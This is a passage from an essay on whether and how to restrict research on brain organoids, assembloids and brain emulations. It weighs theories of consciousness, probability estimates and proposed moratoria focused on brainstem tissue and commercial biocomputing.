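The choice of biological view makes little difference to which existing systems are in the core, but a lot to which future ones would be. If living cells are enough, an assembloid without a brainstem would enter the core once nobody could rule out that it had a workspace. If self-regulation is necessary, the assembloid would also need something like an oxygen supply that it had to control. On the brainstem view, it would need a working source of arousal. Solms's version of the brainstem view would also include an emulation on neuromorphic chips, which the other two biological views exclude.

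An emulation on an ordinary computer stays out of the core whichever biological view we choose, because IIT excludes it. If a regulator left out IIT, as Birch does, and chose Solms's view, the emulation would be in the core. The unbuilt assembloid in the last row is the only system without an animal host that is flagged in all five columns.

The pain-sensing assembloid gets the same verdicts as a plain organoid, although it seems more worrying. The theories mostly address whether a system is conscious, while the pain-sensing neurons affect what its experiences might be like if it were conscious. Anyone designing a moratorium to prevent suffering would need to consider both.

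### What agreement does to the probability

It is tempting to think that three theories pointing at the same system make a stronger case than one. Suppose a regulator gives each theory a weight w, according to how likely it is to be right, and the weights add up to 1. If p is the probability that the system is conscious on each theory, the overall probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose the three theories are equally likely to be right, and an advanced assembloid has a 1% chance of being conscious under each. Its overall probability of being conscious is then 1%. If a faithful emulation has a 90% chance under workspace theory and no chance under the other two, its overall probability is 30%. On these invented numbers, the emulation is thirty times as likely to be conscious as the assembloid, even though only the assembloid is in the agreed core.

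Agreement between theories makes the estimate more stable. The assembloid stays at 1% however the regulator weights the theories, while the emulation could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. This stability makes a rule easier to defend, but it doesn't make the risk larger.

A small probability could still justify some precautions. In his 2025 commentary, Metzinger cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who set the threshold for considering a risk well below 0.1%. The assembloid, at 1%, is well above that threshold. But considering a risk can mean monitoring the tissue or asking for a review. A ban needs a further argument that these milder steps wouldn't be enough.

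Niikawa and colleagues propose assuming that organoids are conscious. This removes the need to choose a theory, but it gives a regulator no way to tell one organoid from another. Birch's approach is more selective, since he takes a risk seriously if at least one credible theory supports it.

### Dissent from outside the three families

The table omits higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents that state to itself. An assembloid could have a thalamus, a brainstem and competing signals without representing its own states, so a higher-order theorist might deny that even the most advanced system in the table was conscious.

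Stricter versions hold that sentience requires parts of the prefrontal cortex found only in primates, which would mean that mice aren't sentient. Birch accepts this as a realistic possibility and cites the higher-order theorist Edmund Rolls as someone whose view points that way. If the core included only cases that this view also flags, the grafted rodents would drop out and the core would be empty. Animal welfare law protects mice despite this disagreement, so requiring unanimity is a stricter standard than society uses for animals, and it gets stricter with every theory we add.

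Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen (not the Owen who examined organoids under IIT) doubt that any of these theories deserves such a role. In October 2026 they answered no to the title question of their *Neuron* paper, *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* According to *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026), they think the theories are so flexible that their supporters can explain away almost any result. On this view, agreement among three theories adds little support for a core, because none of the three has passed a serious test.

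They prefer careful experiments such as one that Adrian Owen's team carried out about twenty years ago. The team asked a patient in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and her brain responded like a healthy volunteer's. The result did not depend on a grand theory. But the method requires a patient who understands the instruction, which no organoid can do. To assess tissue in a dish, scientists have to extend what they know about people and animals, and that requires at least some theory.

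This criticism applies less to the brainstem rule than to the full table, because doctors learned from patients, not from a grand theory, that permanent loss of the brainstem ends consciousness. Someone who agrees with Goodale and Owen could use that finding to explain why present organoids are poor candidates for consciousness. They might be less willing to treat a future organoid with a brainstem as a candidate, because that depends on Merker's and Solms's interpretation of the evidence.

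Others disagree in the opposite direction. In *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, the philosopher Susan Schneider writes that AI systems made from neural cultures and organoids already have at least a basic level of consciousness, because they share the brain's material and some of its organisation. Later in the article, she places biological and neuromorphic systems in a "Grey Zone" where we can't yet tell whether they are conscious. This second, weaker claim is easier to defend, because the cerebellum shares the brain's material too, and people born without one can have otherwise normal cognitive development.

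### Agreeing on the risk but not on the ban

McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, expects research to produce assembloids that can suffer, and thinks it should continue anyway. The best models of some brain disorders will have to be complex, and researchers may even have to put the tissue under stress to develop a treatment. McKeown considers whether laboratories should first create conscious organoids to find the threshold for consciousness, and then stay below it. He rejects this because staying below it might rule out the most useful models. He accepts that critics may accuse him of unfairly favouring his own species.

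McKeown is more pessimistic about the risk than Birch but more permissive about the research, so persuading everyone that assembloids are dangerous wouldn't produce agreement on a moratorium. People also disagree about how much protection a barely sentient system should get. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* treats moral status as something that can come in degrees, so a system with few morally relevant capacities would deserve some protection, but less than a person. That view fits licensing better than a ban.

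Organoids may also spare animals. If a moratorium closed an organoid project and the laboratory used mice instead, the laboratory would be replacing tissue that might be able to suffer with animals that almost certainly can. Birch therefore wants committees to compare the organoid project with the animal one, and would even consider banning some animal experiments that organoids could replace. Metzinger also says in the Sentience Institute interview that animal suffering has priority because it is happening now. This is a strong objection to a broad ban, but a weaker one to a ban on assembloids with a working brainstem, because the more an assembloid resembles a sentient brain, the less is gained by using it in place of a mouse.

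A ban could also mislead the public. Metzinger now thinks the most immediate danger is what he calls social hallucination, in which many people wrongly come to believe that post-biotic systems are conscious. People might reasonably take a ban on organoids as official confirmation that the tissue has feelings. Harris, McGivern and colleagues complain in *Integrating neural organoids and AI* (2026) that speculation about consciousness already distracts from more immediate problems, such as how AI analysis of organoid data could affect medical decisions. But a regulator can deal with medical errors and still write a rule for tissue that doesn't exist yet, as long as it explains that the rule is a precaution.

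Changing the tissue could be an alternative to a ban. De Jongh, Massey and colleagues (2022) report in *Organoids* that researchers have proposed gene editing to prevent organoids from becoming conscious. This resembles Metzinger's idea of blocking one of the conditions for suffering. Nobody knows which genes to edit, however, and for now it would be simpler to leave out the brainstem.

### A narrower core

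One response to these objections is to limit a moratorium to commercial biocomputing. A company that rents out neurons to process information can't usually argue that patients will die without the service, or that it replaces experiments on mice. McKeown's defence of risky research depends on medical benefits, so it wouldn't cover this use. Metzinger also worries that companies will find suffering profitable if it makes a system learn faster. DishBrain's random pulses were meant to drive learning, though nothing suggests that they caused pain.

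The argument for this ban is that little would be lost, not that the danger is great. Today's chip cultures are among the weaker candidates in the table, and under the theories they are no different from an organoid in a hospital laboratory. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because the same rented culture could run a game one week and test a drug the next, and providers don't always ask what it is used for. Banning only commercial work on tissue with pain circuits, a reward system or a working brainstem would be easier to justify, because it would leave today's products alone and remove the incentive to add the parts most likely to matter.

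The other narrow option is to ban tissue with a working brainstem, whoever makes it. Workspace theorists and Solms disagree about what else such tissue would need to be conscious, but both can see that it would have something every conscious human brain requires. IIT gives the brainstem no special status, so its supporters would have to accept the rule as a compromise. Governments would give up fairly little by agreeing to it now, since no laboratory is known to have made such tissue and nobody's treatment depends on it.

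Parkinson's disease kills neurons in the midbrain, so researchers have good reasons to grow midbrain tissue, and a ban on every organoid labelled "midbrain" would stop useful work. Birch's trigger, which requires a sleep–wake cycle, is better because it depends on what the tissue does. But a laboratory could avoid triggering it by keeping the tissue permanently "awake". A safer rule would apply as soon as brainstem tissue reliably changed the state of the cortex connected to it, whether or not it did so in cycles.

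Neither option would cover a faithful emulation of a human brain, which is the clearest case under workspace theory and might be the easiest to copy. Supporters of IIT and Seth's view have no reason of their own to ban one on an ordinary computer. To support a ban, they would have to accept that another credible theory is enough to justify a precaution, as Birch asks of theorists who disagree about the brainstem.
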